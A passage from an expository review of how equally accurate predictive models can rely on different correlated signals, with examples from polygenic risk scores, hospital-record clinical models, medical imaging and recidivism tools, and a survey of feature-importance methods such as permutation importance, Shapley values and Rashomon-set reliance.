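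*Advancing Clinical Implementation of Cardiovascular Polygenic Risk Scores Through Patient-Level Robustness Assessment* supports this interpretation. It compared 16 scores of nearly equal accuracy in 4,137 people, 478 of whom had a first heart attack, stroke or similar event during follow-up. A typical person's results varied by about 18 percentile points in either direction. This variation was no more than chance would produce if all 16 scores were noisy measures of one shared signal, and nearly all of their predictive power came from what they had in common. The variation depended on the number of variants and their weighting rather than on which variants were unique to a score.

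Even so, the noise affected how participants were classified. When the researchers added the genetic scores to SCORE2-OP, a European calculator of cardiovascular risk for older people, 54.6% of participants were in a low-risk category with one score and a high-risk category with another.

Polygenic scores also depend on the population in which researchers estimate the weights. *Benchmarking multi-ancestry prostate cancer polygenic risk scores in a real-world cohort* describes 206 scores built with six methods and data from African, Asian and European populations. The average correlation between two scores was only 0.27, and scores for the same population tended to be more similar. This pattern could reflect differences in linkage disequilibrium, but the population studies also differed in size and therefore in sampling error.

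Within one population, interchangeable variants seem to explain less of the disagreement than estimation error and differences in method do. They matter more when a score is applied to another population, as in the eye-pressure experiment, where all 1,000 models were trained on the same participants with the same method.

Combining scores should reduce the disagreement if it is mostly noise around a shared signal. The study of successive publications combined scores using PRSmix, software that weights existing scores with an elastic net. The combined scores agreed much better about who was at high risk. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each combined score included all the scores published up to that point, so it contained every score in the one before it. HealthDay's *Integrated polygenic risk scores ID risk for eight cardiovascular conditions* (2026) describes a follow-up in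 which Misra and colleagues applied the same software to eight conditions in 245,394 people. Combining scores makes the results more stable, but if all the original scores rely on markers that work only in Europeans, the combined score will too.

### Selecting fewer variants

Another approach is to build a score from fewer variants in the hope that more of them are causal. Univariate-guided sparse regression, or uniLasso, is a version of the lasso that Chatterjee and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has two stages:

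1. For each variant, fit a model that predicts the trait from that variant alone. Use it to predict each person's trait from everyone else's data.
2. Run a lasso with these predictions as the features, and do not allow negative weights.

A variant's final weight is its first-stage slope multiplied by its second-stage weight. The second-stage weight is never negative, so a variant that raises predicted risk by itself can never lower it in the full model. Variants with large individual effects also have an advantage in selection.

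In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data*, Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to about 1.08 million variants in 336,442 White British participants in UK Biobank. The table gives R², the share of variance explained, for height and body mass index, and AUC for the two diseases. The last column is calculated from the overlaps they report.

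| Trait | Variants: lasso | Variants: uniLasso | Accuracy: lasso | Accuracy: uniLasso | Share of uniLasso's variants also in the lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 55,038 | 34,256 | 0.713 | 0.707 | 55% |
| Body mass index | 33,076 | 18,833 | 0.119 | 0.103 | 62% |
| Coronary heart disease | 2,615 | 1,009 | 0.758 | 0.757 | 81% |
| Asthma | 5,556 | 3,030 | 0.619 | 0.620 | 75% |

UniLasso selected 38% to 61% fewer variants than the lasso. Its accuracy was nearly the same for three of the traits, but for body mass index it explained over an eighth less variance than the lasso. These accuracies include the contribution of age and sex, so the genetic parts of the models may differ more than the full models do.

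Richland and colleagues also tried a version in which associations from FinnGen, a Finnish biobank, determine the sign of each weight and the size of its penalty. For coronary heart disease, this version kept only about 19% of uniLasso's variants, but its AUC was 0.760, compared with 0.757 for uniLasso. Both models were trained on the same British data, so using outside information about the variants changed most of the selection with almost no effect on accuracy.

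Richland and colleagues argue that markers add noise to predictions even within one population, because some people carry the marker without the causal variant, or the reverse. They suggest that a sparse model could reduce this problem by putting its weight on or near the causal variants. That is possible, but their results do not show that uniLasso does this, because they tested it only on White British participants and did not check the variants it selected against known causal variants.

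The restriction on signs rules out some bad solutions, such as the formula 2·x1 − x2 in the earlier example with a cause x1 and a proxy x2, because x2 by itself has a positive association with the outcome. But it does little to stop the model from using x2 instead of x1, since their individual slopes are 0.99 and 1. It can also exclude a correct answer. A variant that lowers risk may appear to raise it if people usually inherit it with a stronger harmful variant, and uniLasso cannot then give it the right sign. In the lasso model for height, 12% of the variants had a different sign from their individual association, though this was rare for the other traits.

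### Fine-mapping

Fine-mapping uses statistics to work out which variants in a correlated cluster are likely to be causal. Wang and colleagues introduced a widely used method, SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), in 2020. It models the genetic effect in a region as a sum of several effects, each due to exactly one variant.

SuSiE estimates these effects one at a time. For each effect, it subtracts the current estimates of the others from the trait and calculates the probability that each variant is responsible for what remains. It repeats this until the estimates stop changing, then reports a 95% credible set for each effect, a small group of variants with at least a 95% probability of including the causal one.

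The size of the set shows how well the data can separate the variants. Suppose the estimated effect of a causal variant is 10 times its standard error. A marker with a correlation of 0.99 would typically have an estimate of 9.9 standard errors. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, the odds in favour of the causal variant would be roughly

e^((10² − 9.9²)/2) ≈ 2.7 to 1.

The probabilities are then about 73% and 27%, so the credible set contains both variants. With four times as many participants, the estimates would be about 20 and 19.8 standard errors, and the odds would rise to about 53 to 1, so the set would contain only the causal variant. If the correlation were exactly 1, the probabilities would stay at 50% each with any number of participants.

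A credible set lists the variants that could plausibly be causal, much as a list of close substitutes would show which genes could replace those in a gene panel. The probabilities assigned to these variants are meaningful only if the causal variant was measured. Otherwise, the set can consist entirely of markers that are correlated with the causal variant.

Information from outside the association study can help separate variants that are almost perfectly correlated. Functional annotations record, for example, whether a variant changes a protein or lies in a stretch of DNA that controls a gene. Fine-mapping can give such variants a higher prior probability of being causal. These annotations are a form of expert knowledge, and using them favours variants in parts of the genome whose function biologists already understand. Data from populations in which the variants are correlated differently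 can also help.

Weissbrod and colleagues (2022) used this approach in PolyPred, a polygenic score that combines two predictors. One weights variants by their causal effects, estimated using fine-mapping with functional annotations. The other, BOLT-LMM, is a conventional score that spreads effects over correlated variants. The second predictor is useful because fine-mapping often can't identify the causal variant, and a conventional score still captures effects too small to locate.

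PolyPred, trained on British participants in UK Biobank and tested on 49 diseases and traits, improved accuracy over BOLT-LMM alone by 7% in people of South Asian ancestry and 32% in people of African ancestry. The larger gain in the African-ancestry group would be expected if differences in linkage disequilibrium were part of the problem, because correlations between variants in that group differ more from those in the British training data.

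These percentages are relative to a low starting point. According to *Polygenic risk scores in neurological disorders*, scores from European data have been 1.6 to 4.5 times less accurate in people of other ancestries. Where accuracy is 4.5 times lower, a 32% gain would raise it from 22% of the European level to 29%.

PolyPred also needs some data from the target population to decide how much weight to give each predictor. In its comparison of methods, *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* set aside 500 people from each non-European ancestry for this tuning. A competing method, SBayesRC, also uses functional annotations, but the researchers could apply its European estimates directly to other groups.

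### Limits of causal variants

A score built entirely from causal variants would still be less accurate in some populations, partly because a variant explains more of the differences between people when it is neither very rare nor nearly universal. If a fraction p of chromosomes carry a variant with effect β, it contributes about 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of the trait. This is 0.42β² at a frequency of 30% and 0.095β² at 5%, so a variant with the same effect in both populations can explain over four times as much variance in one as in the other. The original study also had little chance of finding variants that are common in the new population but very rare in the training data, and omitting them lowers accuracy further.

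Accuracy also varies within a single ancestry. In *Risk factors affecting polygenic score performance across diverse cohorts*, Hui, Dudek and colleagues (2024) tested a score for body mass index in 376,729 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry and found an overall R² of 0.076. R² was 0.088 to 0.094 in the fifths of participants with the lowest physical activity, alcohol intake or HDL cholesterol, and 0.049 to 0.067 in the highest fifths. Hui and colleagues describe these differences as comparable to those between ancestries.

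Differences in linkage disequilibrium are an unlikely explanation, because these groups have similar ancestry. Instead, the score's effect was larger in people with a higher body mass index, perhaps because inherited tendencies have more influence under some living conditions. The score's R² also varied with age. Hui and colleagues' regression across several cohorts predicted an R² of 0.048 for 80-year-olds of European ancestry, lower than for people of African ancestry under about 25.

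R² can also be misleading about where a score works best. The score had a higher R² in the youngest fifth of the European participants than in the oldest (0.088 compared with 0.066), but its average squared error was also higher (0.027 compared with 0.022). Body mass index varied more among the younger people, so the score could explain a larger share of the variation and still make larger errors. Comparisons of how well scores transfer between populations should therefore report average error as well as R².

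## Clinical models that rely on physiology or on hospital routine

Correlations between genetic variants come from inheritance and change over many generations, whereas many correlations in patient records come from doctors' and nurses' decisions, so a hospital can change these correlations in a week by rewriting a rota. A model trained on such records can predict an outcome from the patient's physiology, the staff's response to it, or both.

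### Two signals in one record

A laboratory result appears in a patient's record only if someone ordered the test, so it reflects both the patient's condition and someone's judgment that the test was worth doing at that hour. Staff test sick patients more often. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care with a standard rating of their health before the procedure. Patients with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. Researchers who keep only the patients with plenty of data will therefore study an unusually sick group.

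Staff decisions can also contain information missing from the rest of the record. A nurse may ask for a blood test at four in the morning because a patient looks confused, and the test may be the only sign of the nurse's concern in the data.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined how well such decisions predict whether a patient will be alive three years later. They used records of 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Their main example is the white blood cell count, which can be abnormally high in an infection and abnormally low after some cancer treatments. The table compares patients who had a normal count at an unusual time with patients who had an abnormal count at a usual time.

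| Unusual time | Survival, normal count | Ordinary time | Survival, low count | Survival, high count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am | 85.4% | 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday | 87.8% | Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

A normal result at 4 am was a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 pm. The hour itself does not affect a patient's health, but the patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick. Early-morning samples are also much more likely to come from people staying in hospital. Adjusting for hospital stays explained only part of the association with the hour.

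For each of the other types of test, Agniel and colleagues then predicted survival from the results, the timing, or both, always including age, sex and race. The timing variables were the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of that type. Among the 210 types with enough repeated tests, the results or the timing improved the prediction for 174, and timing alone predicted survival better than the results alone for 118 of these.

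For 127 of the 210 types, however, the best model used both. The two signals overlap, but each adds information the other lacks, so removing the timing from one of these models would lose some accuracy. The models were deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time. The timing might add less to a model with access to the whole record, because other entries could supply the same information.

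The meaning of a test order also depends on local custom. Ordering most types of test was associated with lower survival, whatever the result, but ordering 22 types was associated with higher survival. These included cholesterol tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. Customs can change even when patients' health does not. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which new diagnoses related to depression rose sharply once medical practices had a financial reason to screen for it. A model that had learned what a missing diagnosis meant before the change would have been out of date within months.

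### The kidney-injury experiment

Agniel and colleagues mention earlier work in which patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have their creatinine measured between 10 pm and 6 am. D'Amour and colleagues tested how much equally good models differ in their use of such timing.

Fifteen recurrent neural networks, trained on the records of 703,782 patients, predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. A recurrent network reads a record in time order and updates an internal summary at each step. The networks differed only in the random seed and in the type of cell, the component that updates the summary.

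The researchers scored the networks by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of warnings that are correct and recall is the share of cases that the model detects. They normalised the score to compare groups of patients with different rates of kidney injury. On held-out records, the 15 networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

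The stress test altered the held-out records in two ways. The first changed the recorded time of day and left the laboratory values alone. The second also removed some laboratory tests, because the combination of tests that staff order also reflects hospital routine. A network that relied only on creatinine and other measures of kidney function should have made about the same predictions on the altered records as on the originals.

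D'Amour and colleagues report the scores separately for different times of day. On the original records, the best and worst networks differed by about 1.1 to 1.2 points at each time of day. The gap grew modestly, to between 1.4 and 1.6 points when the clock times were changed and to between 1.6 and 2.0 when tests were also removed. Part of the last increase may be unrelated to hospital routine, because removing tests also removes information about the patient.

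D'Amour and colleagues compared individual predictions from two networks with the same type of cell and different seeds, looking for those that the altered records changed from "at risk" to "not at risk" or the reverse. Both networks changed some predictions in each direction, but in different numbers and mostly for different patients or at different times. After a change in routine, a hospital would therefore have missed different cases depending on which network it had installed, and the original test did not reveal this.

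The obvious remedy is to delete the timestamp. In a preliminary run, D'Amour and colleagues trained one network without it. That network scored 36.8, slightly higher than any of the others. One run can't show that deletion improves accuracy, but it is good evidence that the timestamp was unnecessary, which suggests that the problem is underspecification rather than a structural failure.

Deleting the timestamp did not remove the hospital routine from the data, though. The researchers could still recover the time of day from the remaining entries with 85% accuracy. This may explain why the network lost no accuracy. It could have relied on physiology alone or on signs of the routine in those entries, and its accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

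Filling in missing test results has a similar limit. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 laboratory measurements. Hospitals rarely take all of these at once, so its developers trained a separate network to estimate the missing values. They note that the prediction model still has some information about which tests staff ordered.

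### When the misleading signal is the most accurate one

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) discusses models that estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, which could help doctors decide whom to treat at home. The models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk than other patients. This was true in the records, largely because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

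A model that treated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse on held-out patients from the same hospitals, but the kidney network without the timestamp scored as well as the others.

The underlying problem was that the records showed how often patients died under the care they received, whereas a doctor deciding who can safely go home needs to know how often patients would die without that care. Few records of untreated asthma patients existed.

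The case is largely, but not entirely, structural because a model could represent the same pattern in several ways. For example, it might lower its risk estimate for patients with a diagnosis of asthma or for those with a prescription that mostly asthma patients receive. The data could determine the pattern but leave the choice between those features underspecified. Deleting the diagnosis might therefore achieve little, just as deleting the timestamp left most of the information about hospital routine in the kidney data.

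### Conflicting predictions for one patient

Equally accurate models can disagree even when hospital routine stays the same. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using the records of 3.6 million patients in England. They included QRISK3, a risk calculator developed from British health records. All but one of the models used the same predictors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. The models' C statistics, which measure how well a model ranks people by risk, were all about 0.87.

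The models' estimates for individuals were much further apart. Patients with a risk of about 10% according to QRISK3 had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% in one random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% in one neural network. Of the 223,815 patients above the comparison's 7.5% treatment threshold according to QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below it with another model.

Much of this gap arises because several of the machine learning models mishandled censoring. Many patients moved away or changed practice before ten years had passed, and these models treated them as if they had stayed healthy, so the models underestimated risk. The C statistic can't detect this, because halving everyone's estimated risk leaves the ranking unchanged. For 95% of patients, the neural network's estimate minus QRISK3's was between −23.2 and 0.1 percentage points. The network's estimate was therefore nearly always lower, which would not happen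 if the two models were equally valid.

Censoring probably doesn't explain all of the variation. When Li and colleagues excluded the censored patients, the estimates changed in size but varied as much as before. Also, 13.6% of the 691,664 patients at or below the threshold would rise above it with another model. That is about 94,000 people, compared with about 129,000 who would fall below it, and a mistake that lowers estimates can't easily account for the upward movement. Some of that movement may come from Framingham, an older American risk score and the only model with different predictors.

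The study therefore shows that doctors could make different decisions depending on which model they used, but it is weaker evidence about correlated inputs because Li and colleagues did not measure which predictors each model relied on. The developers of QRISK had also chosen the predictors for their likely causal effect on the disease, so the choice between physiology and routine mattered less than in the kidney experiment.

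### Medical images and the effect of larger networks

Medical images allow a cleaner comparison because no patients drop out and researchers can vary only the seed. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on five tasks, one each for abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each task, they trained 50 copies of each of four network designs that had already been trained on ordinary photographs. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

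Of these 1,000 networks, the researchers could statistically distinguish only two from the best network in their batch. They called an image unstable if the 50 copies did not all give it the same diagnosis. The share of unstable images was 1.2% for one design on blood cells and 50% for one design on breast ultrasound.

Both findings depend on the size of the datasets. The breast ultrasound task had 546 training images and 156 test images. With so few test images, networks could differ in accuracy by many percentage points and still count as equally good. A more sensitive test of whether two networks make mistakes on the same images found more differences. On abdominal CT, for example, only 12% of the copies of one design were indistinguishable from the best copy. The definition of instability is also strict, since one network out of 50 predicting differently from the rest is enough.

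Lockfisch and colleagues also compared two networks from the same family, one with 5.3 million adjustable weights and one with 19.5 million. On retinal scans, the larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and full agreement rose by 12.8 points. On the other three tasks, accuracy and agreement each changed by less than one point.

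Earlier theoretical work had suggested that more flexible models would disagree more. Here the larger networks disagreed less when they were more accurate. This is expected, because two models can give an image different labels only if at least one of them is wrong. Greater accuracy therefore limits disagreement, but more accurate models can still rely on a proxy.

### Using disagreement to correct predictions

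One response is to give a diagnosis only when several models agree. Lockfisch and colleagues formed groups of two, five or ten networks and referred an image to a human expert whenever the group was not unanimous. For most tasks, this made the remaining predictions more accurate and more consistent between groups. However, the groups left some images undiagnosed, and some breast ultrasound groups became less consistent.

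Checking whether the networks agree can't catch a mistake that they all make. On the chest X-rays, all the groups made the same wrong prediction for some images. If every network had learned to rely on the same proxy, a hospital using this rule would treat the resulting mistakes as its safest predictions.

Another method uses the outcomes of the patients on whom two models disagree. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested an algorithm called Reconcile, which Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein had proposed. It works as follows:

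1. Find the people for whom the two models' predicted risks differ by more than a chosen amount, and separate those for whom the first model's estimate is higher from those for whom it is lower.
2. In each group, compare the average predictions with the share of people who had the outcome.
3. Correct the model whose average is clearly wrong for that group.
4. Repeat until the models disagree about only a small share of people.

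Suppose one model gives a group of patients an average risk of 10% and another gives 5%. If 9% of them later develop the disease, the second model's average estimate is too low for this group, and raising its estimates will make it more accurate. A check like this would probably have exposed the underestimates in the cardiovascular study, provided the analyst accounted for censoring when calculating the true rate. Roth and colleagues proved that each correction reduces the model's average squared error, so the corrections must eventually end. In tests on five public datasets, including COMPAS but no clinical datasets, the models' predictions became almost identical.

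### Different formulas that agree about individuals

Models with very different weights can still agree. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will return to prison after release. Using data on about 17,500 releases, they built new scoring systems that add up points for features such as education or age at first crime. They collected 78 systems with nearly the same performance on the training data.

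The points for a given feature varied considerably between systems. Even so, two systems chosen at random agreed on 91% of people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. This is far more agreement than accuracy alone would guarantee. If 78 models each misclassify 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the basic scoring system in this study, the average pair might agree on as few as 54%. The systems disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold between the two predictions.

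How reassuring this is depends on the measure. About 30% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one system, which is not far from the 44% that Marx and colleagues found for COMPAS. The 78 systems were also more alike than a random selection of accurate models would be. Singh and Castillo did not allow any system to lower a person's predicted risk because of an unfavourable feature, a kind of constraint that researchers have also applied to models for prostate cancer. They also searched for systems with similar error rates across demographic groups. They suggest that these requirements may have contributed to the agreement, but did not measure how much.

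One proposal for the remaining conflicts is to give each person the lowest risk that any of the systems produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the prisoner. Compared with the basic scoring system, this reduced false alarms from 43.0% to 27.8% of people who did not return to prison, but increased missed cases from 17.0% to 31.1% of those who did. The opposite rule, taking the highest risk, might suit hospital screening for kidney injury, because a missed case can be more harmful than an unnecessary blood test.

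### Why different reliance can stay hidden

Suppose that one kidney model ranks patients by a score based on blood values and another by a score based on timing, and each flags the 10% of patients with the highest scores. The models have no features in common. If the two scores are normally distributed, the share of patients whom exactly one model flags depends on the correlation between them:

| Correlation between the scores | Patients flagged by only one model |
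|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 4.4% |
| 0 | 18% |

At a correlation of 0.99, the models agree on 98% of patients, and someone who saw only their predictions might conclude that they work in much the same way. If a new rota made the timing unrelated to the blood values, the models would disagree as often as two that flagged patients independently at random.

The agreement between the Catalan scoring systems has the same limitation. Singh and Castillo tested them on a later year than most of the training data, but in the same prison system and with the same kind of assessment. Their result is good evidence that most people would have received the same prediction from any of the systems in that year. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if staff began to assess prisoners differently, because systems that assign different points to the same features could then make different predictions.

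Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to physiology or routine, as they did in the image experiments and in many comparisons of polygenic scores, so the number of conflicting predictions is a poor measure of reliance on a proxy. The few patients on whom the two kidney models disagree are still worth examining, because their blood values and timing suggest different risks. In a hospital with 100,000 past patients, 2% would be 2,000 people, enough to show which model had predicted better for them. The timing model would do better if doctors had noticed something the blood tests missed, but the hospital would still not know how that model would perform under a different rota.

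## Measuring which signals a set of good models relies on

Researchers can directly measure how much a model relies on each feature, instead of counting conflicting predictions. They usually measure this reliance with attributions, but different attribution methods can produce very different results for the same model when features are correlated.

### Four scores for two near-duplicates

In the earlier worked example, x1 causes the outcome and x2 is a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with x1. There are four common ways to score the two features:

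- **Permutation importance** shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much a finished model's error rises.
- **Conditional importance** also replaces the feature's values, but only with values that are plausible given the other features.
- **Leave-one-out refitting** deletes the feature, trains a new model and compares its error with that of a model trained on everything.
- **Shapley values** come from adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes.

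The table shows how much the first two methods raise the mean squared error of the four models from the worked example.

| Model | Permuting x1 | Permuting x2 | Conditional, x1 | Conditional, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.99·x2 | 0 | 1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 7.96 | 1.98 | 0.08 | 0 |

Leave-one-out refitting compares two newly trained models, so it gives 0.02 for x1 and 0 for x2 whichever of these models a hospital has installed. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that such a comparison does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. Shapley values, calculated here from the variance that each set of features can explain, give 0.51 for x1 and 0.49 for x2. These are averages over the two orders in which the features can enter. The cause, x1, contributes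 1 if it enters first and 0.02 if it enters second, while the proxy, x2, contributes 0.98 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second.

Only permutation importance clearly distinguishes the model that uses the cause, x1, from the model that uses the proxy, x2. Conditional importance gives x2 a score of zero even in the model that uses only x2, because it replaces the values of x2 with others that have the same relationship to x1. Since x2 predicts the outcome only through x1, the replacement doesn't change the model's error.

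The right method depends on the decision. A hospital about to change its rota needs to know what its current model uses, so permutation is the closest match. If it wants to save money by no longer measuring x2, leave-one-out refitting is better. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) proves that with squared error, a feature's leave-one-out importance is exactly half its conditional importance in the best possible predictor. If two features are exact copies, both measures are zero for each feature, however strongly it predicts the outcome, because either copy can be dropped without increasing the error.

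Shapley values also depend on whether the calculation accounts for correlation between features. If it treats the features as independent, x1 gets no credit for the proxy-only model's predictions. If it accounts for their correlation, x1 gets about 49% of the credit, although the model never uses x1.

### Permutation and impossible cases

Shuffling one of two correlated features produces combinations not found in the data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In the worked example, the difference between x1 and x2 has a standard deviation of 0.14 before shuffling and 1.41 after. About three-quarters of the shuffled cases have a larger difference than 99.7% of the real ones.

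A linear model applies the same weights to combinations of feature values unlike those in its training data, so its permutation scores still reflect those weights. More flexible models can behave unpredictably on such combinations. Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 records with ten features, five of which had equal effects. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation scores from random forests and neural networks placed the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. Scores from linear models kept the correct order.

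In one experiment, random forests were trained on an outcome that depended on x1 but not on a correlated feature x2. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1. For a case with a high x1 and a low x2, a tree has no similar records to average, so some trees use records where both features are high and others use records where both are low. Changing x2 can therefore change the prediction, which makes x2 look important even though it is irrelevant to the outcome. Neural networks have a different problem, which is that their predictions for such cases vary greatly from one training run to the next.

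Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, or drawing plausible replacement values. In their simulations, these methods ranked the features in the same order. But each method requires another model, either of the outcome or of the feature given the others. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose further methods that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation. One uses knockoffs, which are artificial features with the same correlations as the real ones but no additional information about the outcome.

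These alternatives are better for describing a model in the population that produced the data, but they can hide the failure that a proxy causes. Permuting x2 in the worked example raises the four models' errors to 1.00, 1.50, 2.98 and 3.00, the same errors they would have if the correlation fell to 0 after deployment. Unusual combinations of inputs are therefore a useful test if they could occur in practice. For example, a new rota can break the correlation between the hour of a blood test and a patient's creatinine, whereas height in centimetres always determines height in inches.

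### Sharing credit between correlated features

Removing a feature from a model can make it seem unimportant if its effect passes through another feature that remains. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) discuss models that combine gene activity with clinical variables such as tumour stage. Removing the gene data often lowers accuracy only slightly, partly because tumour stage carries much of the same information. But if the genes influence tumour stage, some of its predictive power should be attributed to them.

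The asymmetric Shapley value uses only the orders in which a cause enters before its effect. Genes (G), disease state (D) and confounders (C) can enter in six orders. Requiring G to come before D leaves three: GDC, GCD and CGD. In one simulation, genes were half as important as disease state under the ordinary Shapley value and twice as important under the asymmetric one.

The result depends on the assumed direction. In the worked example, putting x1 first gives scores of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, while putting x2 first gives 0.02 for x1 and 0.98 for x2. The correlation between the features does not show which order is right. Van de Wiel and colleagues argue that genetic changes are often close to the root cause of a disease. This is plausible for inherited variants but less certain for gene activity, which can also change in response to the disease.

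Du and colleagues instead divide credit among the features without assuming a causal direction. They convert the features into independent variables, score those variables, and then distribute the scores to the original features according to how strongly each feature varies with each variable. In the worked example, the standard conversion for normally distributed features gives 0.51 and 0.49, the same as the Shapley values.

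Du and colleagues applied the method to 611 HIV samples with 832 features in 14 groups to see which features predicted resistance to an antibody called VRC01. The three highest-scoring groups described the site where the antibody binds, positions that vary with that site, and sugar molecules that affect binding. These groups are correlated, and they caution that a high score does not show that a group causes resistance or that a model needs it.

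The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the independent variables. When two features are exact copies, one construction in the paper credits each with the whole signal, while the standard conversion credits each with half. Du and colleagues recommend reporting the construction and checking whether the ranking changes under a different one.

### The range of reliance among good models

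Even a perfect attribution method would describe only the model to which an analyst applied it. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate how much any good model could rely on a feature. They define the Rashomon set as

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε}

where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's expected error, f_ref is a benchmark model and ε is the tolerance. A model's reliance on a feature is its error after permuting that feature divided by its error before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the error doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set.

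If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model relies on it. The table shows the range for all linear models in the worked example, with the best model as the benchmark.

| Tolerance | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the lowest error | 1.2 to 6.7 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
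| 2% of the lowest error | 1.0 to 8.8 | 1.0 to 2.9 |

At a tolerance of 1%, every good model relies on the cause, x1, at least slightly, but at 2% the set includes a model that ignores it. An analyst could therefore call x1 indispensable or replaceable depending on a choice of tolerance that few readers would question. That choice depends on how much accuracy the users would give up, which can't be determined from the data.

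Calculating the range means searching a set that usually contains infinitely many models. Fisher and colleagues simplify the search by replacing the ratio with a weighted sum. Let E be a model's error before permuting and S its error after. For the lower end of the range, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a number γ and find the model that minimises γE + S. Call the minimum m, which must not be negative.
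2. Every model in the class then satisfies S ≥ m − γE. Dividing by E shows that any model whose error is at most E_max has a reliance S/E of at least m/E_max − γ.
3. Use a binary search to find the γ that gives the highest lower bound.

A similar search gives the upper end. Both ends are practical to calculate for linear models, including those with a ridge penalty. For some other classes, only the lower end is reasonably easy to calculate, and Fisher and colleagues describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, and they estimate this error by resampling the data because their guaranteed bounds are too wide to be practical.

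Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, the commercial risk score for which the reoffending dataset mentioned earlier is named. Its formula is secret, but its scores for people in one Florida county are public. Within a flexible class of models that predict those scores, they calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unrecorded proxies for them were probably not the main factors in the score. This assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. The assumption could be false even if the models match the scores closely, because models can agree while using different signals, as two kidney models can.

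### Clouds and distributions of importance

Separate ranges for each feature don't show how the features trade off. At a tolerance of 1%, the ranges in the table include a reliance of 1.2 on x1 and 1.0 on x2, but no good model has both, because a model that relies so little on the cause has to rely on the proxy. Dong and Rudin's *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) captures this trade-off by representing each good model as a point whose coordinates are the importance of every feature to that model. In the worked example, the points lie close to a curve, and the corner where both features are unimportant is empty. With many features, analysts can plot the cloud two features at a time. In the paper's experiments on criminal justice, marketing and image data, the importance of a feature differed greatly between models of nearly equal accuracy.

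Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, pool Shapley values across a set of good models and demonstrate the method on criminal justice and medical records. Pooling gives more information about variable importance than a single model does, but it can also produce a ranking that none of the models has. Panel provenance measures this problem for gene lists.

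The set of good models also changes with the sample. According to *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), the size of the Rashomon set and the range of reliance are unstable across bootstrap samples, datasets drawn at random, with repeats, from the original records. The paper proposes finding the good models on many bootstrap samples, calculating the feature's importance to each model, and combining the results into one distribution. An analyst can then report an average importance or an interval containing most of the values, instead of two extremes that may each depend on one unusual model.

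This kind of distribution describes the models in the chosen class, so it doesn't give the probability that a feature is a cause. If a signal has many near-duplicate measurements and the analyst doesn't score them as a group, the distribution may also understate the signal's importance, because of the same vote splitting that affects stability selection.

### When an important feature is missing

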